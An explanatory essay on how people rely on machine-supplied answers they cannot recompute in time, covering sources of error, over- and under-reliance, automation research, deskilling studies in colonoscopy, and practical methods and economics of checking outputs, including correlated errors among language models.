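# Relying on machine-supplied data that people cannot work out in time

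## What does it mean for a machine to supply data a person cannot work out in time?

Machine-supplied data is a number, fact, document or option that a person gets from a machine and uses, but could not have produced in the time available. Drivers, nurses, lawyers and pilots act on such data every day, mostly without trouble. But the shortage of time that makes the machine useful also makes it hard to tell, before acting, whether the machine's output is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) lists several disciplines that study what people do in that position, each with its own emphasis: human–computer interaction, cognitive science, psychology, computer science and management science.

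### Three everyday cases

A driver types a destination into a satellite navigation device. The device has a road map and its current position, and may also receive traffic reports. It returns a route and an arrival time, and the driver follows the route or turns off it and arrives on time or late. Finding the route means comparing a vast number of paths through a network of junctions. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015), a survey of the algorithms, reports that some newer methods answer a query on a continent-sized road network in a few hundred nanoseconds, and that others that account for current traffic take less than a second. A person with a paper atlas could find a decent route in a few minutes, but not while driving, and could not show that it was the quickest.

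A person with type 1 diabetes has to decide how much insulin to take before a meal. The Omnipod 5, an insulin pump that a phone app can control, includes a calculator for this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes its inputs in the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*: the carbohydrate that the user enters, a recent glucose reading and its rate of change, the insulin still active from earlier doses, and three personal settings. Products differ in the details, but the textbook sum is

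dose = carbohydrate ÷ ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active

where the ratio is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is how far one unit lowers blood glucose. Take a meal of 60 g, a ratio of 10 g per unit, a glucose reading of 180 mg/dL against a target of 120, a correction factor of 30 and one unit still active. The dose is 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. Most people could manage that much on paper. The awkward part is the insulin still active, which depends on the size and timing of every recent dose and on how quickly insulin wears off. The user looks at the suggested dose, changes it or confirms it, and the pump delivers it.

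The last case is a lawyer who has a week to find, among 40,000 emails, the ones that mention a side agreement. At a minute each, reading them all would take about seventeen working weeks. A search program returns a list in a second or so. The lawyer decides which emails to open and which to put before the court, and that choice partly determines whether the client wins.

In each case, a machine takes an input and returns an output, a person decides what to do with it, and a consequence follows. The person may accept the output after seeing it (adoption), or may let the machine act without seeing its output first (delegation).

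### Calculation, retrieval and inference

A calculation applies fixed, written rules to its inputs, so anyone with the inputs, the rules and enough time could repeat it and get the same answer. The insulin dose is a calculation, and so is the choice of route once every stretch of road has a travel time.

Retrieved information already exists in a source, as the lawyer's emails did in the archive before the search began. A person can trace the information to that source and check whether the machine reproduced it accurately, but the source itself may be wrong.

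A statistical model's inference is an estimate based on patterns in past examples, and it has no derivation that a person can follow. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what software the EU's AI Act covers, give the spam filter as an example. People label a large set of emails as spam or not spam. A program learns from them how an email's features relate to its label, without anyone writing the rule, and then uses what it learned to classify new emails.

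A neural network is also arithmetic, and a sufficiently patient person could multiply through all its stored numbers and get the same output. But this would show only that the computer had run properly. A statistical model can produce a wrong estimate even when its inputs and arithmetic are right, and nothing in the working shows where it went wrong. With the insulin formula, by contrast, right inputs and arithmetic guarantee the right answer to the sum, and anyone who doubts the formula can dispute it term by term.

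One screen often mixes all of these. On a navigation display, the street names come from a map database and the route is a calculation. The arrival time could be a calculation or an inference. *MobilityDL* (2024), a review of machine learning on movement data, explains that the travel times behind it may be historical averages for a given season, weekday and hour, or may come from a trained model. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes one such model, a neural network deployed in Google Maps. It works on a graph of road segments, with each segment's length, road class, and current and past speeds. The driver sees only a number of minutes and isn't shown which method produced it.

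The boundaries are blurry. The European Commission excludes averages, spreadsheets and database filters from the legal definition of AI as "basic data processing", along with some simple prediction methods that technically count as machine learning. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties singles out the exclusion of those methods in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* and complains that the guidelines add to the confusion. It has a point, but the legal definition doesn't address the question that matters to a user. Expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, are AI under the Commission's reading, but a person can trace their steps, so here they count as calculation. Using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast, which is the Commission's own example of a system outside the definition, is harder to classify because a child could follow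 the derivation but the forecast can still be badly wrong.

### Four sources of error

Wrong inputs, out-of-date data and faulty software can cause errors in any kind of output. Invented content comes only from statistical inference, mainly from generative models, which write text or make images.

| Source of error | Calculation | Retrieved information | Statistical inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | A 60 g meal goes in as 90 g | A misspelt surname finds no emails | A diagnostic model receives another patient's scan |
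| Out-of-date data | The stored insulin ratio dates from last year | The guideline on screen has a newer edition | The model learned traffic patterns from before a bridge opened |
| Faulty software | The program drops a decimal point | The index skips scanned pages | The program feeds in measurements in the wrong order |
| Invented content | Does not arise | Does not arise if the program returns only stored text | A chatbot produces a court case that never existed |

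Correct arithmetic gives little protection against a wrong input, as the mistyped meal shows. With 90 g entered instead of 60 g, the machine follows its rules exactly and calculates 9 + 2 − 1 = 10 units, three more than the meal needs. Each extra unit lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, so the predicted level is 30 mg/dL instead of 120, which is a medical emergency.

Designers can make bad inputs and stale sources easier to spot. In its 2026 guidance on decision-support software for clinicians, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling list the required inputs and explain how to obtain them. It also recommends that the output flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values, and that clinicians be able to identify the underlying sources, such as a practice guideline with its date or version. These measures don't correct a wrong but plausible number that someone has typed in by mistake.

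A software fault can look like a user's typing error. Some versions of the Omnipod 5 app for Android phones dropped the decimal point when a user entered a dose below one unit without a leading zero, so ".2" became 2 units and ".20" could become 20. The FDA recorded two injuries and no deaths. The users had typed the dose they meant, but the wrong figure then appeared on the confirmation screen, where a careful user could still catch it. The iPhone version later had a similar fault. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025), the app did not recognise a comma as a decimal separator, so 0.1 unit could become 1 unit on a phone with certain regional settings. Both faults were in the code that reads the user's entry, not in the dose formula.

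Invented content has a different origin. In its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "confabulation" for false or erroneous content that a system presents with confidence. NIST treats it as a natural result of how these models work. A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from statistical patterns in its training text. A likely continuation may be false, so the model can invent content without malfunctioning. It can also make up the citations and reasoning that appear to support its answer.

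Retrieval and inference are easiest to confuse here. If the lawyer asks a chatbot about the side agreement, the reply may contain a date, a sender and a quotation, and look just like something from the archive. It may be from the archive, or it may only be a likely-sounding string of words. An output is retrieved information only if the source exists and contains it.

A statistical estimate can also be wrong when none of these four faults is present. If a lorry overturns on the route ten minutes after the driver sets off, an arrival time that was sound when it was calculated becomes wrong. Estimates are inherently uncertain, and a single figure on a display does not show that uncertainty.

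### Slow to find, quick to test

People can often check a machine's answer even when they could not have worked it out quickly, though they often confuse the two difficulties. For example, to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, a person with a pencil would have to try the primes in turn and would succeed at the twenty-fourth, 89. If a machine gives the answer as 89 and 97, the same person can confirm it with one multiplication.

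The everyday cases are partly like this. The lawyer can open any email on the list and see at once whether it mentions the side agreement. But to be sure that the search missed nothing, someone would have to spend the seventeen weeks reading the other emails. A driver can see from a map that a route leads to the destination, but has no similarly easy way to check that no other route is faster. So a single output can contain one claim that is quick to check and another that takes nearly as long to check as it did to find, and people may well check the first and feel reassured about the second.

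People can check some answers only after the event. They can compare a predicted arrival time with the actual one. A statement that a patient has a 12% chance of a heart attack within ten years is harder to check, because neither outcome in that one patient would confirm or refute it. Checking it requires a record of many such patients.

Checking whether an output is right takes time, effort and skill, and whether a person can do it depends as much on the time available as on the problem. US law leaves some decision-support software outside device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions meets this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. With more time, the clinician might be able to check the same recommendation fully.

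### Reliance, bias and stakes

Over-reliance means following the machine when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Ibrahim and colleagues also count handing the machine a decision it should not have. Under-reliance means not following the machine when it is right, as when a driver dismisses a correct warning of a jam ahead and spends an hour in it. Parasuraman and Riley paired the two in 1997, calling them misuse and disuse.

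Reliance is something a person does, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. They also warn against reading too much into how often people agree with a machine, since people who agree often may be accepting all of its mistakes. They consider reliance appropriate when the person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts accordingly.

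If over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, a person with no time to check can over-rely even while following the best policy available. Suppose a machine is right 95 times in 100, and a person working alone against the clock is right 80 times. If the person cannot tell the good outputs from the bad, following the machine every time leads to five errors, all of which count as over-reliance. Ignoring it every time avoids over-reliance but leads to twenty errors. Over-reliance in this sense depends on the outcome, but some writers use the word for a careless process instead. When Ibrahim and colleagues classified reported AI incidents, for example, they counted cases in which people relied on a system without adequate verification or supervision.

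Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a pharmacist may overlook a dangerous pair of drugs because no interaction warning appeared on the screen. The FDA calls this an error of omission, and following incorrect advice an error of commission. It expects the bias to grow when action is urgent. But a person can follow a wrong instruction without automation bias. A driver on an unlit road in an unfamiliar country may do so because there is no other evidence to go on.

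Stakes are what people could lose if the answer is wrong. A wrong turn delays the driver by ten minutes, while a wrong dose can put someone in hospital. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Stakes are the second part, so two machines with the same error rate can pose very different risks.

Rejecting a correct answer and accepting an incorrect one can also have unequal stakes. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that this is so for community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers, and the patient gets the usual care. If she accepts an incorrect one, she may give the wrong dose. The paper concludes that designers should guard against over-reliance first. That seems right where the usual care is decent,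 but the argument depends on a safe fallback, which a pilot who dismisses a correct warning of high ground ahead does not have.

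## How is the work divided between the person and the machine?

The driver, the pump user and the lawyer each give part of a job to a machine and keep the rest. Researchers first tried to decide who should do what by comparing the abilities of people and machines. That works up to a point, but it doesn't show how the person's part changes once the machine has taken over its share.

### Two early proposals

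In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control, in which he and nine co-authors listed eleven comparisons between people and machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list. People seemed better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general conclusion) and exercising judgement. Machines seemed better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation) and doing many things at once. Someone who took the list literally would automate whatever the machine does better and leave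 the rest to the person.

Route-finding and insulin calculations fit Fitts's 1951 list well. The lawyer's search doesn't, because the list assigned long-term storage and recall to people. De Winter and Dodou accept that machines have since overtaken people on some entries, and that machine learning is a kind of inductive reasoning. Fitts and his co-authors had warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build.

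In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) describes tracking his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot them. At one point he needed to compare six experiments on how noise affects the understanding of speech. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their data, after which he needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He feared that his use of time was typical, though he hoped it wasn't. The 85% is anecdotal, since he was the only subject and kept a less detailed log than he had planned.

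In the partnership J. C. R. Licklider proposed in 1960, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. People would also handle the rare situations for which the program had no routine. All this had to happen fast enough to keep up with a person's thinking, whereas a computer user at the time might formulate a problem one day and get the answer the following week.

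But the drudgery of converting the data from the six experiments himself showed Licklider that their definitions disagreed. Someone who receives the six curves from a machine can draw the same insight from them in a few seconds, but may not know that the curves depend on a conversion, let alone whether the machine did it properly.

### One task in four stages

In Fitts's list, each task goes entirely to the person or to the machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided tasks more finely, into four stages that designers can automate to different extents: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The insulin dose from the previous section involves all four stages. Each row in the table adds to the machine's share of the work.

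| Stage | What the machine takes over | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | A sensor measures glucose and the pump keeps a log of doses | Estimates the carbohydrate, works out how much insulin is still active, calculates a dose and injects it |
| Analysing | The app works out that one unit is still active and shows where glucose is heading | Puts this together with the meal and any plans for exercise, then settles on a dose |
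| Choosing | The app suggests 7 units | Confirms, changes or rejects the suggestion |
| Acting | The pump delivers 7 units | Watches for signs of trouble and steps in |

By the third row, the person is asking whether anything is wrong with 7 instead of how much they need. By the fourth, they may have nothing to do until something goes wrong.

Each stage can also be automated to different levels. When choosing, a machine may list several options, recommend one, go ahead unless the person objects, or go ahead without asking. A high level at one stage doesn't require a high level at the next, so a hospital could automate diagnosis completely and still leave treatment to a doctor.

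### Is supplying data safer than recommending a decision?

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The analysis counted automation as greater if the automation extended to a later stage or did more within a stage. For each experiment, it calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and how well people did. A value of +1 means that more automation always went with better results, −1 that it always went with worse ones, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

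While the machine worked, more automation went with better performance, with an average correlation of +0.51. Nine experiments also measured how people managed by hand after the machine broke down, and there more automation went with worse performance, with an average correlation of −0.34.

Six of the experiments compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose what to do. The pattern was much stronger in these six, at +0.68 in normal running and −0.90 after a breakdown. The authors suggest that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation. They recommend that designers leave people some part in choosing and acting where they may have to take over.

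This is the main evidence for having the machine only supply data, and it is weaker than the correlation of −0.90 suggests. The results for the individual experiments imply that only two of the six measured recovery by hand, with values of −0.82 and −1. Members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis ran both. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a consistent drop scores −1 whether it is small or disastrous. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

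One of the 18, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), points in a somewhat different direction. People whose machine selected the option had lower workload and better awareness of the situation, though their performance improved only slightly. Taking people out of the last stage, carrying out the action, was what hurt recovery. Kaber has since suggested that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agree, and want researchers to move from constrained artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

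A bigger difficulty is that the −0.90 describes failures in which the machine stopped and people had to resume the task by hand. Machines that supply data often keep running and give a wrong number instead. Suppose the app reports that no insulin is still active when in fact one unit is. A user who does the rest of the sum by hand from that figure gets 8 units instead of 7, and an app that recommends a dose would also get 8. Choosing the dose oneself therefore doesn't protect against a wrong figure. The meta-analysis included some errors of this kind, such as following incorrect advice, in its measure of situation awareness. That measure fell slightly as automation increased (−0.29 on average), but results varied between experiments, and two showed the opposite.

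So supplying data probably leaves people better prepared to take over when the machine stops, but there is much less reason to think it protects them when the machine is wrong without any sign of it.

### Delegation and adoption

Because a person who delegates hasn't seen the output, delegation calls for different knowledge from adoption.

To delegate well, people need to know how often the machine is right on each kind of case, how often they would be right themselves, and how serious a mistake would be. They also have to recognise which kind of case they have. Suppose a radiologist has 1,000 scans to classify, of which 900 are routine and 100 unusual. The machine is right on 95% of the routine scans and 60% of the unusual ones, and she is right on 80% of both. If she delegates everything, she gets 855 + 60 = 915 right answers. If she delegates only the routine scans, she gets 855 + 80 =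 935. She can make this gain without checking the machine's outputs, but she must be able to spot an unusual scan and know that the machine is less accurate than she is on those scans.

To adopt well, she needs some way to tell whether an output is right, such as knowledge of the subject or a second source. Suppose she now looks at all 1,000 outputs, of which 85 are wrong. She overrides 40 of the wrong ones and 60 of the right ones, and her own answers are right 80% of the time. She corrects 32 errors and introduces 12, which again leaves 935 right answers. If she is more suspicious and overrides 200 right outputs as well as the same 40 wrong ones, she introduces 40 errors and ends up with 907 right answers, fewer than if she had accepted everything. With these figures, overriding improves her results only if more than one in five of the outputs she overrides are wrong.

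Someone can be good at one of these and poor at the other, which is why it was useful that researchers measured them separately in a trivia tournament, described later. A doctor new to a program may judge its individual answers well and have no idea which cases to leave to it. An engineer who has seen its error rates may be in the opposite position. (Whether either of them would do better with the machine than the machine alone is a question for a later section.)

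In many jobs, a machine used only to gather information also makes some decisions that nobody checks. The lawyer with 40,000 emails reads those on the program's list and picks out the ones that matter, but she lets the program reject the rest, which nobody will open.

Adoption can also turn into delegation when time runs short. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives the example of military targeting, where software can cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds. An officer may still press the button, but it is doubtful how much control anyone can have in that time. Seeing the output adds little to what the officer knows if there is no chance to assess it.

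### The trouble with swapping tasks

Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that moving a task from person to machine changes the rest of the job, which everything so far has assumed stays the same. In their article, *MABA–MABA or Abracadabra?* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), they rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. Dekker argued in a later book that using a computer's strength to make up for a human weakness also creates new strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody anticipated. Dekker and Woods wanted developers to stop asking who does what and ask how to make an automated system a good team player.

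The insulin calculator relieves the user of some arithmetic but adds tasks that did not exist when the user did the sum on paper. The user has to enter the carbohydrate correctly, keep three personal settings up to date and read the confirmation screen closely enough to notice a lost decimal point. An engineer who only moved "calculation" from the person's list to the machine's would have missed the added tasks.

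De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough scientific theory of what gets automated. They say it captures the main pattern, which is that people hand over work that machines do better, and that it was never a design manual. They complain that theories of teamwork between people and machines give no explicit answer about whether to automate a given function, and are hard to prove wrong. They also cite Gavan Lintern, who argued that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon the question of allocation. Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

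The defence is reasonable, but it does not answer the objection. A theory can correctly predict that machines will do the arithmetic without predicting how people will read confirmation screens. As Lintern says, designers have to decide who does what. They then have to re-examine the job left for the person, because automating part of a job changes the rest of it.

### Losing the practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the most awkward of these changes in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to supervise the machine and take over in situations it can't handle. These situations tend to be unusual, so the person needs more skill than the old routine required. But people acquire and keep that skill through routine work, which the machine now does. The first supervisors can rely on what they learned before automation, but later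 ones may never have learned it.

De Winter and Dodou point out that much of this was recognized in 1951 by Fitts and his co-authors, who urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over if it broke down. They also warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in manual control. Aviation has since adopted the partial remedy of encouraging pilots to fly by hand occasionally, which The Straits Times mentions.

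With machine-supplied data, lost practice matters because people can lose their sense of what a right answer looks like, not because they might have to take over. Nobody expects a driver to compare millions of routes in place of a navigation device. But someone who has only ever pressed "confirm" on an insulin dose may not know that 20 units for a sandwich is absurd, as someone who has worked out doses for years would.

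Researchers can use colonoscopy to test whether skill declines. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.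 Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

A drop of that size is worrying, but the study's design can't establish that AI caused it. The same doctors appear in both periods, and there was no comparison group who never used the software. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for both, but in more than a third of cases they did not know why the patient had come. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. The number of advanced adenomas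 found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mainly have missed less serious growths.

Even if AI did cause the drop, lost practice seems an unlikely explanation. In the second period the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations, nearly half, without AI. It is hard to believe that people with decades of experience forgot within three months how to find adenomas while still doing so every week. They may instead have got used to the software's prompts and searched less actively when it was off. Such a habit could form quickly and might fade quickly too.

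Later work has not confirmed the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences such as patients' age and reason for the examination, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. A three-year study at a single centre, where half the examination rooms had the software, also reported no evidence of deskilling.

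The Norwegian results don't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval allows for odds up to 24% lower than before. The measure ignores polyps under 5 mm, so it could miss a decline in finding small ones. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the well over a year between the first phase and the last, so ordinary progress could have hidden some harm. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything when it was removed.

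## How can a person check an answer they cannot recompute?

How thoroughly people can check an answer depends on the claims it contains, whether they are out of practice at working it out or never could. Suppose a van driver leaves a depot, makes ten deliveries and comes back. The driver can make the ten stops in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders. A routing program picks one, gives its length as 52 km and reports that no other order is shorter.

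By ticking the stops off a list, the driver can confirm that the route visits all ten. Adding up the eleven legs on a map confirms the 52 km. Each takes a minute or two. But to confirm that no other order is shorter, the driver would have to go through all the rest, and at one second each that takes six weeks without sleep. (Three weeks, if the driver realises that a route is as long backwards as forwards.)

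The driver can check a route's length and completeness by looking at that route alone. The claim that it is the shortest covers all 3,628,800 possible routes. Claims about every alternative are usually hard to confirm, though they may be easy to refute. A single 49 km route would prove the program wrong, but failing to find one in ten minutes would be little evidence that the program is right.

Sometimes extra information makes a hard claim easier to check. A round trip uses two legs at every location, one to arrive and one to leave. So if the driver adds up the two shortest legs at each of the eleven locations and halves the total, no round trip can be shorter than the result. If that comes to 50 km, the 52 km route is at most 2 km longer than the shortest one. Most drivers would accept that, even though it doesn't prove that the route is the shortest.

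In computer science, a "certificate" is information that lets someone confirm an answer much faster than they could find it. Confirming the answer can still be hard. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes a mathematical counterexample that researchers found with the help of language models, along with a certificate that they checked by computer algebra. Asking the models to criticise the proof reduced false claims of correctness but didn't catch every error. The work still needed experts, who spent most of their effort verifying arguments instead of producing them.

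### Range, balance and source

A gross-error check is a quick test that catches answers far outside the plausible range. If the farthest stop is 18 km from the depot by the shortest road, a round trip that includes it cannot be under 36 km. If the route is actually 52 km, this test catches a program that misplaces the decimal point and reports 5.2 km, but misses one that reports 47 km. The person checking also has to know the plausible range, and the test can raise a false alarm when a case is unusual.

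Some answers contain numbers that must add up to a known total. If the van carries 64 parcels, the quantities on the delivery sheet must add up to 64. A sheet that adds up to 55 contains a mistake, and the gap of nine is a clue to the cause. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so a bookkeeper would look for an error such as a 21 entered as 12. Checking the total can catch small errors that a range check would miss. It can't catch two errors that cancel out, or parcels for Mill Road that the program has assigned to Mill Lane. It also fails if the clerk got the figure of 64 by adding up the sheet, because the totals will then agree whatever is in the van.

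A person may be able to check a factual claim by tracing it to a source. They can check whether the source exists, whether it contains the cited passage, whether the passage supports the claim, and whether the source is right. Each check takes more work than the one before, and people who stop after the first can miss many errors. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, includes a tool that only looks up each reference's DOI, the identifier that publishers register for an article. The tool caught 57% of the bad citations in the easiest tier, but only about 12% and 9% in the two harder tiers. A working DOI doesn't prove that the authors and title listed with it are correct, or that the article supports the sentence that cites it.

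Tracing a claim can also cost far more than producing it. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of machine-written misinformation, two cheap language models wrote articles for about a tenth of a cent each. Checking each of those articles with an automated fact-checker cost over 20 cents, by the study's estimate. Across all the models, web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost.

### Two calculations, one input

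A second calculation can catch errors too small for a range check. Suppose two tools are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent. Both will then be wrong in 0.01% of cases (1% × 1%), or 100 in a million. Comparing the two answers will still expose most of these errors, because tools that fail for unrelated reasons rarely produce the same wrong number.

Now suppose that half of each tool's errors come from a shared input, such as a weight that someone typed once and both tools used. That input is wrong in 0.5% of cases, and both tools then fail. Each tool also fails independently in about 0.5% of cases, so both fail independently in only another 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025%. In total, both fail in about 0.5% of cases, or roughly 5,000 in a million, which is fifty times as many as before. When the shared input is wrong, the tools will usually agree on the wrong number.

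This is a common-cause error: one fault makes two supposedly independent checks fail together. Buying a better second tool hardly helps. Even a tool that made no errors of its own would repeat the 5,000 that come from the input. To catch those, someone has to go back to where the weight came from. (Airline crews have run into this problem with take-off calculations, which a later section describes.)

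The shared input can also be another person's answer. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. The research review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* describes one set of observations in which nurses did the second check over 90% of the time, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most of the others, what the first nurse said or did influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. The review recommends that the second nurse work from the original order before looking at the first nurse's check.

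Radiotherapy departments come closer to an independent check. For the more complex kinds of treatment, they typically check each plan before the patient receives it, either by measuring the radiation or by recalculating the dose with separate software (*Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation*). *Towards Effective and Efficient Patient-Specific Quality Assurance for Spot Scanning Proton Therapy* describes one such recalculation. The second program uses the same general type of algorithm as the hospital's planning system, but its developers modelled the depth and spread of the beam by different methods, so it should catch a mistake in either model of the beam. A weakness of that type of algorithm could still affect both programs, and so could a wrong prescription. The department also measures the dose and examines the log files in which the treatment machine records what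 it delivered. Sun, Rangaraj and colleagues (2012) write in *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation* that their field generally accepts that no single method can detect every possible error.

### Asking another model

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may put the same question to another company's chatbot. But the two have probably learned from much of the same text, and their errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs, so these models are poorer checks on one another.

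A vote among many models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could have told from the votes which answer was right.

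Extra numerical estimates add little when their errors are correlated. If the errors of *n* estimates have an average correlation of *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different small models making rough numerical estimates, so thirty answers are worth 30 ÷ 18.1, or 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which makes the three models worth about 1.2. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three of them are worth 1.9 to 2.5. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the errors of more accurate models tend to overlap more, so there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

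Asking a second model is still worth the few seconds it takes. If the two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, though agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right.

### When does a check pay?

A check pays if

chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss > cost of the check

Suppose a builder's software calculates a quote. A wrong quote costs the firm £2,000 on average, and a check takes £10 of someone's time and catches 80% of errors. If 1% of quotes are wrong, a check is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £16, so it pays. If 0.1% are wrong, it is worth £1.60 and doesn't. The break-even point is an error rate of 0.625%. Higher stakes can reverse the result: if a wrong quote costs £20,000, a check is worth £16 even at the lower error rate. (The rule ignores the cost of false alarms, which would make checks slightly less attractive.)

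On average, the rule gives the same result for one quote as for a thousand, but following it feels very different. At the 1% error rate, an estimator who skips a check saves £10 for certain, and 99 times in 100 there was no error to find, so skipping looks sensible every time. Over 1,000 quotes, though, the firm saves £10,000 in checks and loses £16,000 through eight errors that those checks would have caught, most of which the estimator may never hear about.

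At the 0.1% rate, skipping the check is the better choice for a single quote, but it can do harm over many quotes because machine errors often repeat. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that someone has entered the wrong price for timber, and the software uses this price in 1,000 quotes. The possible loss is then £2 million, and one £10 check of the timber price is worth £1,600. If each estimator thinks only about the quote on the desk, nobody will check the price. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse asked why a full check was necessary when the dose had not changed for three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is reasonable if someone checked the dose properly on Wednesday, but otherwise every later shift repeats the mistake.

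The rule also requires a known error rate, which people can only learn by checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which an error in a machine's draft takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if nobody catches it. Checking then stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that a program's error rate is below that level, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

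Longer checks usually bring diminishing returns. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes how people typically notice the obvious errors early and then need to recompute, consult outside sources or call in an expert to find more. Lijo models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up an error. With the same figures as before, a person should spend about 12 minutes checking a draft from a program that is wrong 10% of the time, and about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time. Either way, about 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain an error. A better program therefore saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until it is good enough to use unchecked.

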